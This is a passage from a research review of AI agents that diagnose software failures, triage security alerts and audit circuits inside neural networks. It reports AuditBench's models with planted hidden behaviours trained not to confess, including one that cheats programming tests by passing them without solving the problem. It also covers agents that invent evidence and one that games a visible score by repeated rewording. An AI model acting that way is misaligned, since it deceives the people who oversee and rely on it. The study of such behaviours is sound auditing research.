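| Blamed the service with the most obvious symptoms | 42% | 33% |
| Misread what a record meant, for example by reversing caller and callee | 86% | 62% |
| Kept an early theory despite contrary evidence | 28% | 35% |

Qwen3.5-Plus more often failed to collect the evidence, while Claude more often collected it but misread it. Similar errors occurred in runs that reached the right answer. On a second benchmark with six agents, incorrect runs averaged 3.29 types of error, compared with 0.71 for correct runs.

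Lu and colleagues used these findings to build DiagGuard, an add-on for existing agents. It gives the agent an overview of the available data, prompts it to check its approach before starting, and requires it to reconcile its answer with the evidence before finishing. DiagGuard raised accuracy in all 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The largest gain was for mABC on the model Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, a combination that was right in only 3.5% of cases without DiagGuard.

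DiagGuard also made the agents use more tokens, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gain. In a test on 400 cases, the initial and final checks on their own used more tokens than the full system but raised accuracy by only 4.1 points, compared with 9.0 for the full system.

On the second benchmark, the share of runs with an untested link fell from 57.3% to 44.7%, but misreadings did not become less common. The reminders apparently made agents run more of the necessary tests without making them better at interpreting the results. Unlike many of the scripted agents described earlier, DiagGuard adds checks but leaves the agent to direct the investigation.

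### A possible path isn't necessarily the real one

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) simplified the task to study reasoning separately from data analysis. A program found the abnormal readings in advance, and the models could consult a map of the system's components and their connections. The researchers ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses with six open-weight models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, two sizes of Qwen 3, Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. All six date from 2024 or 2025, so the error rates may not apply to current models.

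The task was still hard for the models. Each model gave three possible diagnoses. In the best configuration, one of the three had the right component and fault type in 36% of cases on a system called MicroSS and 9% on Online Boutique.

The study also scored the path in each diagnosis, but checked only that it existed on the map. When it alternated between reasoning and tool calls, Llama 3.3 gave at least one valid path in 73% of cases on Online Boutique, but the right component and type of fault in only 1.7%. A path can be valid even if it starts from the wrong cause, because most components connect to the symptom by some route.

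An attribution graph could mislead an auditor in the same way, although this is an inference. The graph usually contains many paths to the answer, so an auditor can copy one correctly without showing that the model relied on it.

Leaving out the trace alerts usually made the paths more valid, by up to 28 percentage points. Riddell and colleagues observed that the models focused on recorded calls and overlooked other connections, such as which components ran on the same machine. The trace alerts were also numerous and noisy.

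The researchers sorted reasoning errors into 16 types in three groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Running the investigation | Repeating steps without progress; treating imagined tool results as real |
| Knowledge of software failures | Misreading a metric; blaming the component that merely reported the symptom |
| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; relying on weak evidence; settling on one explanation too early |

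GPT-5 looked for these errors in 3,073 runs. It found an average of 4.6 error types per run when the model answered in one step, 4.8 when it planned first, and 5.1 when it alternated between reasoning and tool calls. The most common were errors in how the model supported a particular diagnosis, including weak or invented evidence. Arithmetic errors were rare.

Four errors were most strongly associated with wrong answers: settling on one explanation too early, repeating steps, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and failing to change course after contrary evidence. When any one of them was present, the chance of a correct answer was at least 15 percentage points lower. This doesn't show that the errors caused the wrong answers, since a difficult case could produce both.

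Relying on weak evidence was associated with more correct answers, probably because the task required three diagnoses even when the model had good evidence for only one. A model could get the first one right and then invent support for the others. An agent asked for a fixed number of suspects is likely to include some that it has little evidence for.

### Where explanations of circuits go wrong

An agent can also describe a circuit correctly without testing its description. Khan and colleagues measured how often HyVE's explanations were right and rated the steps that led to them. Their benchmark has 84 small networks with 163 components (120 MLPs and 43 attention heads). They left out two versions of the Mary and John task because a model might have memorized the published answer.

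The table shows HyVE's results with four models. The first three columns and the last one cover the whole benchmark, while the other two cover a sample of 17 components that people rated.

| Model | Correct labels | Quality of component descriptions | Correct task descriptions | Hypotheses fully supported by observations | Quality of test plans (0 to 2) | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
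| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 16 of 17 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 16 of 17 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 16 of 17 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 7 of 17 | 0.71 | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look. Of the five possible labels, three apply only to MLPs and two only to attention heads, so giving each component the most common label for its type would score 0.64 without any experiments. The descriptions are a better test, and Qwen-3-Coder fell furthest behind on them.

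The stronger models had more trouble testing hypotheses than forming them, but for different reasons. GPT-5.4 wrote the best test plans, but only about half of its code ran, so it often finished without a supported hypothesis. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans were weaker. Many errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as wrong array shapes or misuse of the supplied functions. The plan ratings are less certain than the other figures because the sample was small and the two raters often disagreed.

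The network that calculates the running share of tokens that are "x" gives examples of a good test and an incomplete one. HyVE, using Claude, proposed that the MLP detects each "x". HyVE then copied the MLP's output from an "x" to another token and vice versa. This changed the network's answer by 97% to 99% of the amount expected from exchanging the tokens themselves, which is strong evidence for the claim.

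According to one of HyVE's descriptions, the attention head pays more attention to positions containing "x", but it actually attends equally to every position so far. One test plan for this head was to switch it off and measure the change in the output. That would not show how the head distributes its attention, so the test could succeed without exposing the mistake.

HyVE tries up to three hypotheses for each component. If it can't support any of them, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. But the instructions for the final summary put every explanation under the heading "Validated hypotheses", so a reader might not know which ones had passed a test.

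When Khan and colleagues removed HyVE's testing stage, the loss in correct task descriptions varied from model to model:

| Model | With testing | Without testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Testing clearly helped Gemini, and probably Claude. The differences for the other two models are small enough to be due to chance. Even Gemini kept more than four-fifths of its score without testing, so a correct task description is poor evidence that the agent tested its explanation. HyVE is instructed to trust the example inputs and outputs over what it found inside the network when the two conflict, so it can describe the task correctly even if it has misunderstood the components.

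Khan and colleagues conclude that nobody should accept a plausible explanation without a successful causal test. They also want failed and incomplete experiments to remain visible to reviewers of the agent's work.

### A record for each step

Circuit auditors could follow this advice by reporting, for each step in a claimed path, the effect they predicted, the intervention they ran, the result, and any tests that failed or that they did not run. This proposal is an inference from the studies above, and no published study appears to have tested it on circuit auditors.

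Suppose an auditor reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to "Austin". A language model could write this without opening the attribution graph, because it already knows that Dallas is in Texas. Suppose also that the auditor ran only two interventions, the ones by Lindsey and colleagues described at the beginning. Its record would look like this:

| Claimed step | Predicted effect | Intervention and result | What remains untested |
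|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas features activate Texas features | Suppressing the Dallas features weakens the Texas features but not the "capital" features | Suppressed the Dallas features. The Texas features weakened, the "capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals | Whether the Texas features weaken as much when attention is free to change |
| Texas features determine which capital the model names | Replacing them with California features makes the model answer "Sacramento" | Made the replacement. The model answered "Sacramento" | Other states |
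| "Capital" features make the model name a capital | Suppressing them makes the model answer with something else, such as "Texas" | Not run | The whole step |
| Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly | Suppressing them makes "Austin" less likely even if the Texas features stay at their normal strength | Not run | The strength of this shortcut |

The record supports the claim that the Texas features help determine which capital the model names. It doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes, because suppressing the Dallas features weakens both routes. The last row describes a test that would separate them. Without the record, a reader might assume the auditor had ruled out the shortcut.

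If the code for a test crashes, the auditor should not record this as an intervention that had no effect, because a test that didn't run provides no evidence either way.

The rule works only if the auditor can't invent the table's entries. Riddell and colleagues found models that treated imagined tool results as real, and Claude Code sometimes explained a network without loading it. The harness should therefore save each prediction before the test runs, then copy the intervention and the measured result from its own log. Keeping the measurements next to the auditor's interpretation would also help reviewers catch misreadings, which DiagGuard's reminders didn't reduce.

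Predictions also have to be specific. In the running-share network, "Switching off this head will change the output" is true under many explanations of the head. Testing the prediction "The head will attend equally to every earlier position" would have exposed the mistake.

Agents that diagnose recorded software failures can't intervene, but they can keep a similar record by running queries. For the link from inventory to cart, the agent might predict that cart's slow spans contain equally slow inventory spans, while cart's other work takes as long as usual. It would then report the query it ran and the timings it found, or state that the inventory spans were missing.

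## What happens when a tool flags more than people can check?

The more a diagnostic tool reports, the less attention people give each item. When most alerts need no action, they start to skim, ignore or silence them, which engineers call alert fatigue. Software teams have struggled with it for years, and circuit researchers may soon face it too, because language models can now annotate thousands of attribution graphs.

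### How alerts pile up

A monitoring program sends an alert when a measurement breaks a rule, for example when a server's processor use passes 80%. An urgent alert that interrupts an engineer is called a page. Google's engineers write that people who get too many pages sometimes ignore a real one.

*Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) analysed more than 4 million alerts from two years at Huawei Cloud and surveyed 18 of its on-call engineers. Seventeen said that alert storms, when many alerts arrive together, greatly tired them. One storm produced 2,751 alerts in five hours, or about 550 an hour, while experienced engineers estimated that a team can deal with 200 at most. About 30% of the storm's alerts were repeats of a single low-priority warning. Storms also include cascades, in which one failure sets off alerts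 in every service that depends on it.

*AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes an unnamed internet company where most systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute. Over nine days, four of its systems produced 10.7 million alerts and 618 incidents, or about 17,000 alerts per incident. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or between 2 and 13 a day, were real attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a rule, but the activity was legitimate business.

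These figures show that people get too many alerts, but not how much worse they perform as a result. In *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020), 51 people each judged 50 alerts about suspicious logins. For one group, 50% of the alerts were false, and for the other, 86% were. Both groups judged about three-quarters of the alerts correctly. However, the median participant finished in 16 minutes, which is too short to reproduce the effect of weeks of false alarms. Similar overall accuracy could also hide a difference in the share of real attacks each group caught.

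Medicine has more direct evidence. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) give two possible reasons, which are that people may have too much to process or may stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. Any reduction in volume should help if the main problem is overload, but removing repeats matters most if it is repetition.

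### Four remedies and what they can hide

The best-known remedy is to alert on harm to users instead of on unusual internal behavior. Ewaschuk, a former Google engineer, points out in *My Philosophy on Alerting*, the essay on which Google's chapter is based, that users don't care whether a database server is down if another has taken over and their requests still succeed. The injected faults described earlier support this approach, since customers wouldn't have noticed any effect from most of them.

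The evidence that the remedy works comes mostly from experience. Google's Bigtable storage team had so many alerts that it often missed the few problems that affected users. The team temporarily relaxed its target for response times and turned off email alerts, which gave it time to fix the underlying faults. The relaxed target covered only the fastest 75% of requests, so the slowest quarter could have become slower without setting off an alert.

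Some faults also don't harm users until it is too late to prevent an outage. In the small online shop, the inventory service's memory use might climb for hours before a page loads slowly. Ewaschuk therefore makes an exception for resources that are about to run out.

Even an alert about failed requests needs a sensible threshold. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* uses the example of a service that promises to answer 99.9% of requests successfully over 30 days. The 0.1% that may fail is its error budget. A rule that fires whenever 0.1% of requests fail within ten minutes could produce 144 alerts a day while the service kept its promise. Google's alternative measures how fast the service is using up its budget. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so a service that uses 5% of its budget in one hour is spending it 36 times too fast:

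burn rate = 0.05 × 720 = 36

Minor trouble doesn't set off an alert at that rate. But neither would a service with a steady burn rate of 35, which would use up the month's budget in under 21 hours. Google therefore recommends combining several rates and time windows. It advises against another common fix, waiting to alert until a problem has lasted for some time. With a ten-minute wait, a service could fail completely for five minutes out of every ten without causing an alert.

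A second remedy is to group alerts that share a cause. The engineers in the Huawei study considered this effective, but Yang and colleagues note that the engineers could judge it only by feel. Yu and colleagues measured the effect of a program that compares real alerts with an imaginary one that fires every minute. The program discards real alerts that tend to occur alongside the imaginary one, because these are probably constant background noise. It removed about 95% of alerts. Two older methods, which drop alerts that closely resemble others, removed 87% to 91%. Most of the alerts these older methods kept were important, but they also discarded some critical ones.

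A large reduction in alerts can therefore be a bad sign, and it may still not be enough. In the company's gaming system, removing 95% of alerts would leave about 15,500 a day for about 15 incidents. A real but unrepaired fault might also recur every minute and look like background noise. Grouping whole services carries a similar risk. Google warns that the complete failure of one small service may not count as significant for the group.

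Teams can also remove or narrow alerts that nobody acts on. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied what happens afterwards, using nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. When a rule causes false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore a particular program or user. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted as long even when the rule was the only one that covered a type of attack. Of the exclusions based on a file's location or name, 64.1% would also exempt an attacker who simply chose the right file name.

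Each exclusion solves an immediate problem and may have been reasonable when someone added it, but nobody has the job of checking whether it is still safe. An expiry date would at least force someone to look again. Merging duplicate rules is a safer way to reduce noise because it should leave coverage unchanged. When a language model proposed changes to 1,174 rules at the company Yu and colleagues describe, engineers accepted 32% of the proposals overall but at least 80% of the mergers.

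The last of the four remedies is to track how many alerts led to action. Ewaschuk considers an alert "broken" if it is right less than half of the time. This share is the alert's precision, which differs from its recall:

precision = alerts about real problems / all alerts

recall = real problems that caused an alert / all real problems

Tracking the team's responses to alerts measures only precision. Fatigue can distort even that, because a tired engineer who closes a real alert as harmless makes a useful rule look less precise than it is. Measuring recall requires knowing about problems that caused no alert. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes planting synthetic attacks in a security centre's data and checking whether its analysts report them.

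### Language models as first readers

A newer option is to have a language model read every alert and pass on only the suspicious ones. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of doing this on 1,247 security alerts, 225 of them from a simulated attack. Every approach dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

The agents often treated an empty search as a reason to dismiss an alert, although it meant only that one search had found nothing. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones. The agents also gathered no more evidence before dismissing an alert than before passing it on, even though a dismissed alert may never get another look.

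Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without sharing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It passed on 230 alerts, which works out to 218 attack alerts and 12 false alarms. It did almost as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model.

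This result needs the same check as the software benchmarks described earlier. In the sample, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity. A program that forwarded only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Nobody could have chosen those rules without knowing which alerts were attacks, but the test was probably easier than its realistic setting suggests. AIDA's success is therefore less striking than it first appears, and the failures of the first five approaches are more striking.

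*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) shows what a filter gives up to keep the list short:

| Model and method | Attacks kept | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Flash-lite, without tools | 30% | 2.7 |
| Flash-lite, investigating with tools | 47% | 18.7 |
| Gemini 4, without tools | 37% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4, investigating with tools | 41% | 9.3 |

The first filter discarded most of the attacks, but an analyst who saw only the short list would probably think it was excellent. A harness that let flash-lite close an alert only when the model was highly confident kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts that flash-lite had previously closed, but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

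A circuit auditor that screens graphs faces the same choice. Requiring more evidence to discard a graph than to flag one would be sensible, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### When the thing sought is rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare enough. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attribution graphs contain a certain mechanism, such as one that makes a model hide what it knows. A detector finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 9 of the 10 real cases, but also about 50 of the other 990, so only 15% of its flags are right:

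precision = 9 / (9 + 0.05 × 990) = 0.15

Forgetting how rare the real cases are is called the base-rate fallacy, and security researchers have studied it for decades. A better detection rate hardly helps here. If the detector found all 10 cases, its precision would rise only to 17%. Fewer false flags help much more:

| Other graphs wrongly flagged | Real cases flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
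|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 2% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 0.9% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

If a tool correctly flags 9 items and there are 990 it should not flag, a flag is as likely to be right as wrong only if the false-flag rate falls to about 0.9%, which produces about 9 false flags.

The same arithmetic applies to AIDA. Its 12 false alarms were only 1.2% of the harmless alerts, but attack alerts made up 18% of the sample. In a security centre with 100,000 alerts a day and 10 real attacks, AIDA would produce about 10 correct warnings and 1,200 false ones at the same error rates.

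A second test can raise the share of flags that are correct. Suppose an auditor runs an intervention on every flagged graph, and it also confirms 90% of real cases and 5% of the others. About 8 real cases and 2 or 3 false ones would remain, so more than three-quarters of the final flags would be right. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. For example, a second language model that reads the same feature labels may be misled by the same wrong label.

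### Screening 1,000 attribution graphs

Patel and colleagues tried such a screening with the supernode method described earlier. They collected 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages that Gemma-2-2B continued correctly but without high confidence, leaving out those where the next word was something like "the". GPT-5 mini annotated the graphs. This would cost about $50 in total, while annotating them by hand would take more than 1,000 hours.

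GPT-5.4 then rated each annotated graph from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether the model seemed to use an unstated intermediate concept, whether it considered several answers at once, and whether the route to the answer was unexpected. The researchers used the ratings to select 10 graphs for manual review and found 2 interesting.

One graph came from a passage about a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model's next word was "Fork". The graph contained features for rivers, although the passage hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning to name a river. But "North Fork" is a common river name, so the features could also reflect that association without any planning. The other graph came from a passage about a film that had won the Academy Award for "Best", and it had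 separate supernodes for several award categories.

The screening was a proof of concept, and Patel and colleagues didn't measure its precision or recall. The rate of two interesting graphs in ten, or 20%, isn't comparable to the 15% precision in the invented example, because "interesting" is a looser standard than containing a specified mechanism, and someone else might have picked different graphs. With only ten cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

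Nobody checked a sample of the other 990 graphs, so we don't know how many interesting ones the screening missed. GPT-5.4 saw the names of the supernodes and descriptions of some influential features, but not the edges, so it could have overlooked a graph that connected familiar features in an unusual way.

Limiting the review to ten graphs prevents fatigue, but it also fixes the number of flags in advance, regardless of how many interesting graphs the collection contains. Reviewing a random sample of the rejected graphs would help show how many were missed. If reviewers checked 100 of the 990 and found no interesting ones, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 30 remained. That is a lot of work for a weak guarantee, but without such a check, a researcher can't treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a mechanism is absent.

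### Would people catch the mistakes?

All of this assumes that a person checking a flagged item can tell whether the tool is right. A result from Parkhamchuk and Payne seems to cast doubt on this. They compared three sets of explanations for 27 features from Gemma-2-2B. One set came from interpretability researchers, one from an agent that could run experiments, and one from Delphi, a standard program that asks a language model to describe examples of a feature's activity. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both automated sets and scored all three.

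Their summary gives the researchers 58%, the agent 82% and Delphi 84%. However, the 58% comes from a single test, while the other two figures are averages over three. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Explanations by | Predicting which sentences activate the feature | Predicting which tokens activate it | Average of all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |
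| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |

The researchers still came last, and they had the best score on only one feature. But the scores measure how well Claude can use an explanation to make predictions, which is not the same as its accuracy. For one feature, a researcher wrote that it responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". That explanation scored 59% on the sentence test. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%, although it left out the other two phrases.

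Parkhamchuk and Payne think the researchers' explanations were better by the standards they had set, such as covering unusual cases and effects on the output. More than 98% of a feature's activity is weaker and messier than the clearest examples suggest, and an explanation that allows for this is harder for a language model to apply. The agent could see its scores as it worked. It once tried 45 rewordings to gain 2 percentage points, without investigating further. When Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 of Delphi's explanations by hand, they judged 19 inadequate.

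That judgement depends on the researchers' own criteria, so it doesn't prove they were right. They call the results weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores, because many features have no simple description. The comparison is even weaker evidence about human review, since writing an explanation from scratch is a different task from deciding whether a flagged graph is a false alarm.

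It is unclear how reliably human review catches a tool's mistakes. Reviewers can't correct mistakes in graphs they never see, and parts of experts' published accounts of circuits have turned out to be doubtful. A direct test would mix flagged graphs with randomly chosen unflagged ones, hide which are which, and have two people judge each graph independently. If the reviewers often disagreed, or found the unflagged graphs just as interesting, their approval would be little evidence that a flag was right.

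## How can a circuit auditor be tested on mechanisms that are already known?

If human reviewers may miss an auditor's mistakes, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Software engineers create such cases by injecting faults, so they know what they broke and when. Researchers can similarly build a mechanism into a neural network or train the network to behave in a particular way. In both fields, doing this carelessly can make a test too easy, impossible or misleading.

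### What a sound fault injection needs

Bi and colleagues had to check other people's injections when they assembled their 90 cases. They screened 542 cases, and 348 passed.

| Reason for excluding a case | Cases |
|---|---|
| The period before the fault was not clean, or another fault was close by | 69 |
| Neither a language model nor an automatic check found evidence of the fault | 56 |
| Some of the data were incomplete | 38 |
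| The fault began late, with less than a third of the failure period left | 37 |
| The case contained several faults where there should have been one | 20 |
| The faulty component or its data were missing | 14 |
| The labels contradicted each other | 8 |
| The case failed an initial filter for multiple faults | 5 |

These counts add up to more than the 194 excluded cases because some cases broke several rules.

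The most common problem matters because most localizers compare the failure with the period before it. Fang and colleagues let the system warm up for four minutes, then recorded four minutes of normal running and four of failure. They also had to repair Train Ticket because several of its services had too little memory by default and slowed down unpredictably under heavier load. A localizer could have mistaken these slowdowns for the injected fault.

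The second requirement is a check that the fault took effect, because a localizer can find a fault that left no evidence only by luck. Fang and colleagues kept only faults that customers would notice, which ruled out most of their injections, while Bi and colleagues required only some evidence in the telemetry. A stricter check leaves fewer of the subtle faults that also occur in real systems.

Labels should also cover several levels of detail. If one running copy of a service is faulty, so is the service, and a tool may identify the service but not the copy. Fang and colleagues record each fault at every level that applies, from the service down to the function in its code. Bi and colleagues found that when a whole machine was at fault, the agents mentioned it in 85% to 90% of runs but usually blamed something running on it, a near miss that a simple right-or-wrong score would hide.

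Finally, the data must not contain clues left by the injection tool. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) describes this problem in ITBench, a benchmark of failures in computer systems. In cases created with the tool Chaos Mesh, the labelled root cause is the tool's own injection object, which appears in the evidence but would not exist in a real outage. With these objects removed and the affected service as the correct answer, the paper's system found the right service in 8 of 12 cases. Bi and colleagues likewise removed the injection tools' components, spans, log lines and events.

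### Compiling a program into a network

The closest equivalent for a circuit auditor is a network whose internal steps the researchers chose. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do.

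The network that calculates the running share of "x" tokens comes from such a program. For the input "x a c x", the first instruction marks each "x" as 1 and every other token as 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second instruction averages the marks up to and including each token, which gives the shares 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr first builds a graph of the program's operations and lists the values that each can produce. It turns operations on single tokens into MLPs, and operations that move information between tokens into attention heads. Then it arranges these in layers, so that each result is computed before the operations that use it, and writes the weights. Each result gets its own dimensions in the network's state. The running-share network's state has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the shares.

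Because no training is involved, researchers know exactly what each component does. But the resulting network is very different from an ordinary one. Most of its weights are zero, and no two quantities share a dimension, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into the same dimensions. An auditor could read the marks directly from their dimension, which it could not do in a real language model.

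### Training a network to use a planted circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) keep the known circuit but train a new network to implement it. Their collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit. The method extends interchange intervention training, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced.

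As an invented example, take a program that counts the "x" tokens and subtracts the number of "y" tokens. The researchers assign the first count to one component of the network and the second count to another. A third component has no assigned job. Training then combines three exercises:

1. The network reads "x x y" and should answer 2 − 1 = 1.
2. The network also reads "x y y", and the training program copies the activity of the "x" component from this run into the first one. The same swap in the original program combines one "x" from the second text with one "y" from the first, so the network should now answer 1 − 1 = 0.
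3. The training program copies the activity of the unassigned component instead. This component should have no influence, so the answer should still be 1.

The second exercise is what forces the network to use the planted steps. Neither text on its own gives the answer 0, so the network can reliably produce it only if the "x" component carries the count of "x" and nothing else that matters. After each exercise, training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error:

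total error = error on ordinary inputs + error after swapping assigned components + *w* × error after swapping unassigned components

The weight *w* ranged from 0.4 to 10 in the 16 networks that Gupta and colleagues studied most closely. They trained each network until it passed every swap on a separate set of inputs.

The original method lacked the third exercise, so it could leave in place unplanned components that affect the output. Suppose one component calculates 3*x* + 2, as planned, while a second adds *x* and a third subtracts it. The second and third cancel out, so the network passes the first two exercises, even though changing either of them alone would alter the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the planned circuit did influence the output in networks trained the original way, but had little effect in theirs.

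Only the planned components mattered when the researchers replaced a component's activity with its average, but some others also mattered when they set it to zero. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may not fully describe the mechanism, although researchers widely consider setting activity to zero an unreliable test.

Planting a circuit can also fail altogether. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used this method on 30 more programs, but 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. Another program didn't compile in time, which left eight usable networks. Without the test on new inputs, an auditor could have received a perfect score for describing a program that the network didn't run.

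Training a network to contain a known circuit can also affect the test results. Gupta and colleagues compared methods for finding circuits and showed that ACDC, which intervenes on connections, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which relies on gradients to estimate how the output would respond to tiny changes. Earlier tests on published circuits hadn't shown a clear difference between the two. But gradients in the planted networks were unusually small, possibly because the networks had been trained to perfect scores, so Subnetwork Probing may have done worse because of how the circuits were planted. Small gradients don't always hurt performance, since another gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC.

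### Models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can also train a large language model to behave in a certain way and ask an agent to identify the behaviour. The taboo models with secret words are one example. In these tests the researchers know the behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests, and arguing against laws to regulate AI. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that show it and others on invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. They confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

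The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it gave ten predictions, and the investigation succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
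| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Only the last of these tools works on the model's internals. It did harm because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The five internal tools tested helped somewhat on models trained on documents with the weaker method against confession, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stronger method, they made the results slightly worse on average.

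A tool could reveal good evidence without helping the agent. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and it missed the cheating.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Across all tools, average success was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest type. It works by continuing raw text, which suits those models because they had learned from documents. Like the objects left by Chaos Mesh, the traces of the training may have revealed part of the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues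 cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

For a circuit auditor, the larger limitation is that AuditBench scores only whether the agent identifies the behaviour. An agent can talk to a model and discover that it opposes AI regulation without learning which features are responsible. To test the explanation too, researchers could ask the auditor to name those features and predict how suppressing them will change the behaviour, then score that prediction separately.

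### A test without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that requires neither a planted mechanism nor a human explanation. If an auditor assigns the same role to two attention heads, swapping them should hardly change the model's behavior.

An attention head has two sets of weights. One determines which tokens it draws information from, and the other determines what information it passes on. The researchers exchange each set between two heads in turn and measure how much the model's probabilities for the next token change:

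distance between two heads = average of (change after exchanging where they look) and (change after exchanging what they pass on)

They average this over 40 examples for every pair of heads. The silhouette score, a standard measure of how well items fit their groups, then compares each head's own group with the nearest other one:

score = (distance to nearest other group − distance within own group) / the larger of the two

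If a head is on average 0.1 away from its own group and 0.4 from the nearest other one, it scores (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.75. A negative score means the head would fit better elsewhere. These are the average scores for five published circuits:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
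| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent and the one-shot prompt both did better than random grouping, but the heads in their groups were often about as close to another group as to their own. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the published ones, but on Pythia-160M score and agreement were almost unrelated.

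The score depends only on how the auditor groups the heads, not on its descriptions of them. If an auditor sorted the heads perfectly but attached every description to the wrong group, its score would stay the same. The published groups for the objects-in-boxes circuit score fairly well, even though the description "value fetcher" fits some of those heads poorly. The measure also covers only attention heads and needs at least two groups of them, so it can't score the published analysis of the circuit that compares years, which gives all eight heads the same role.

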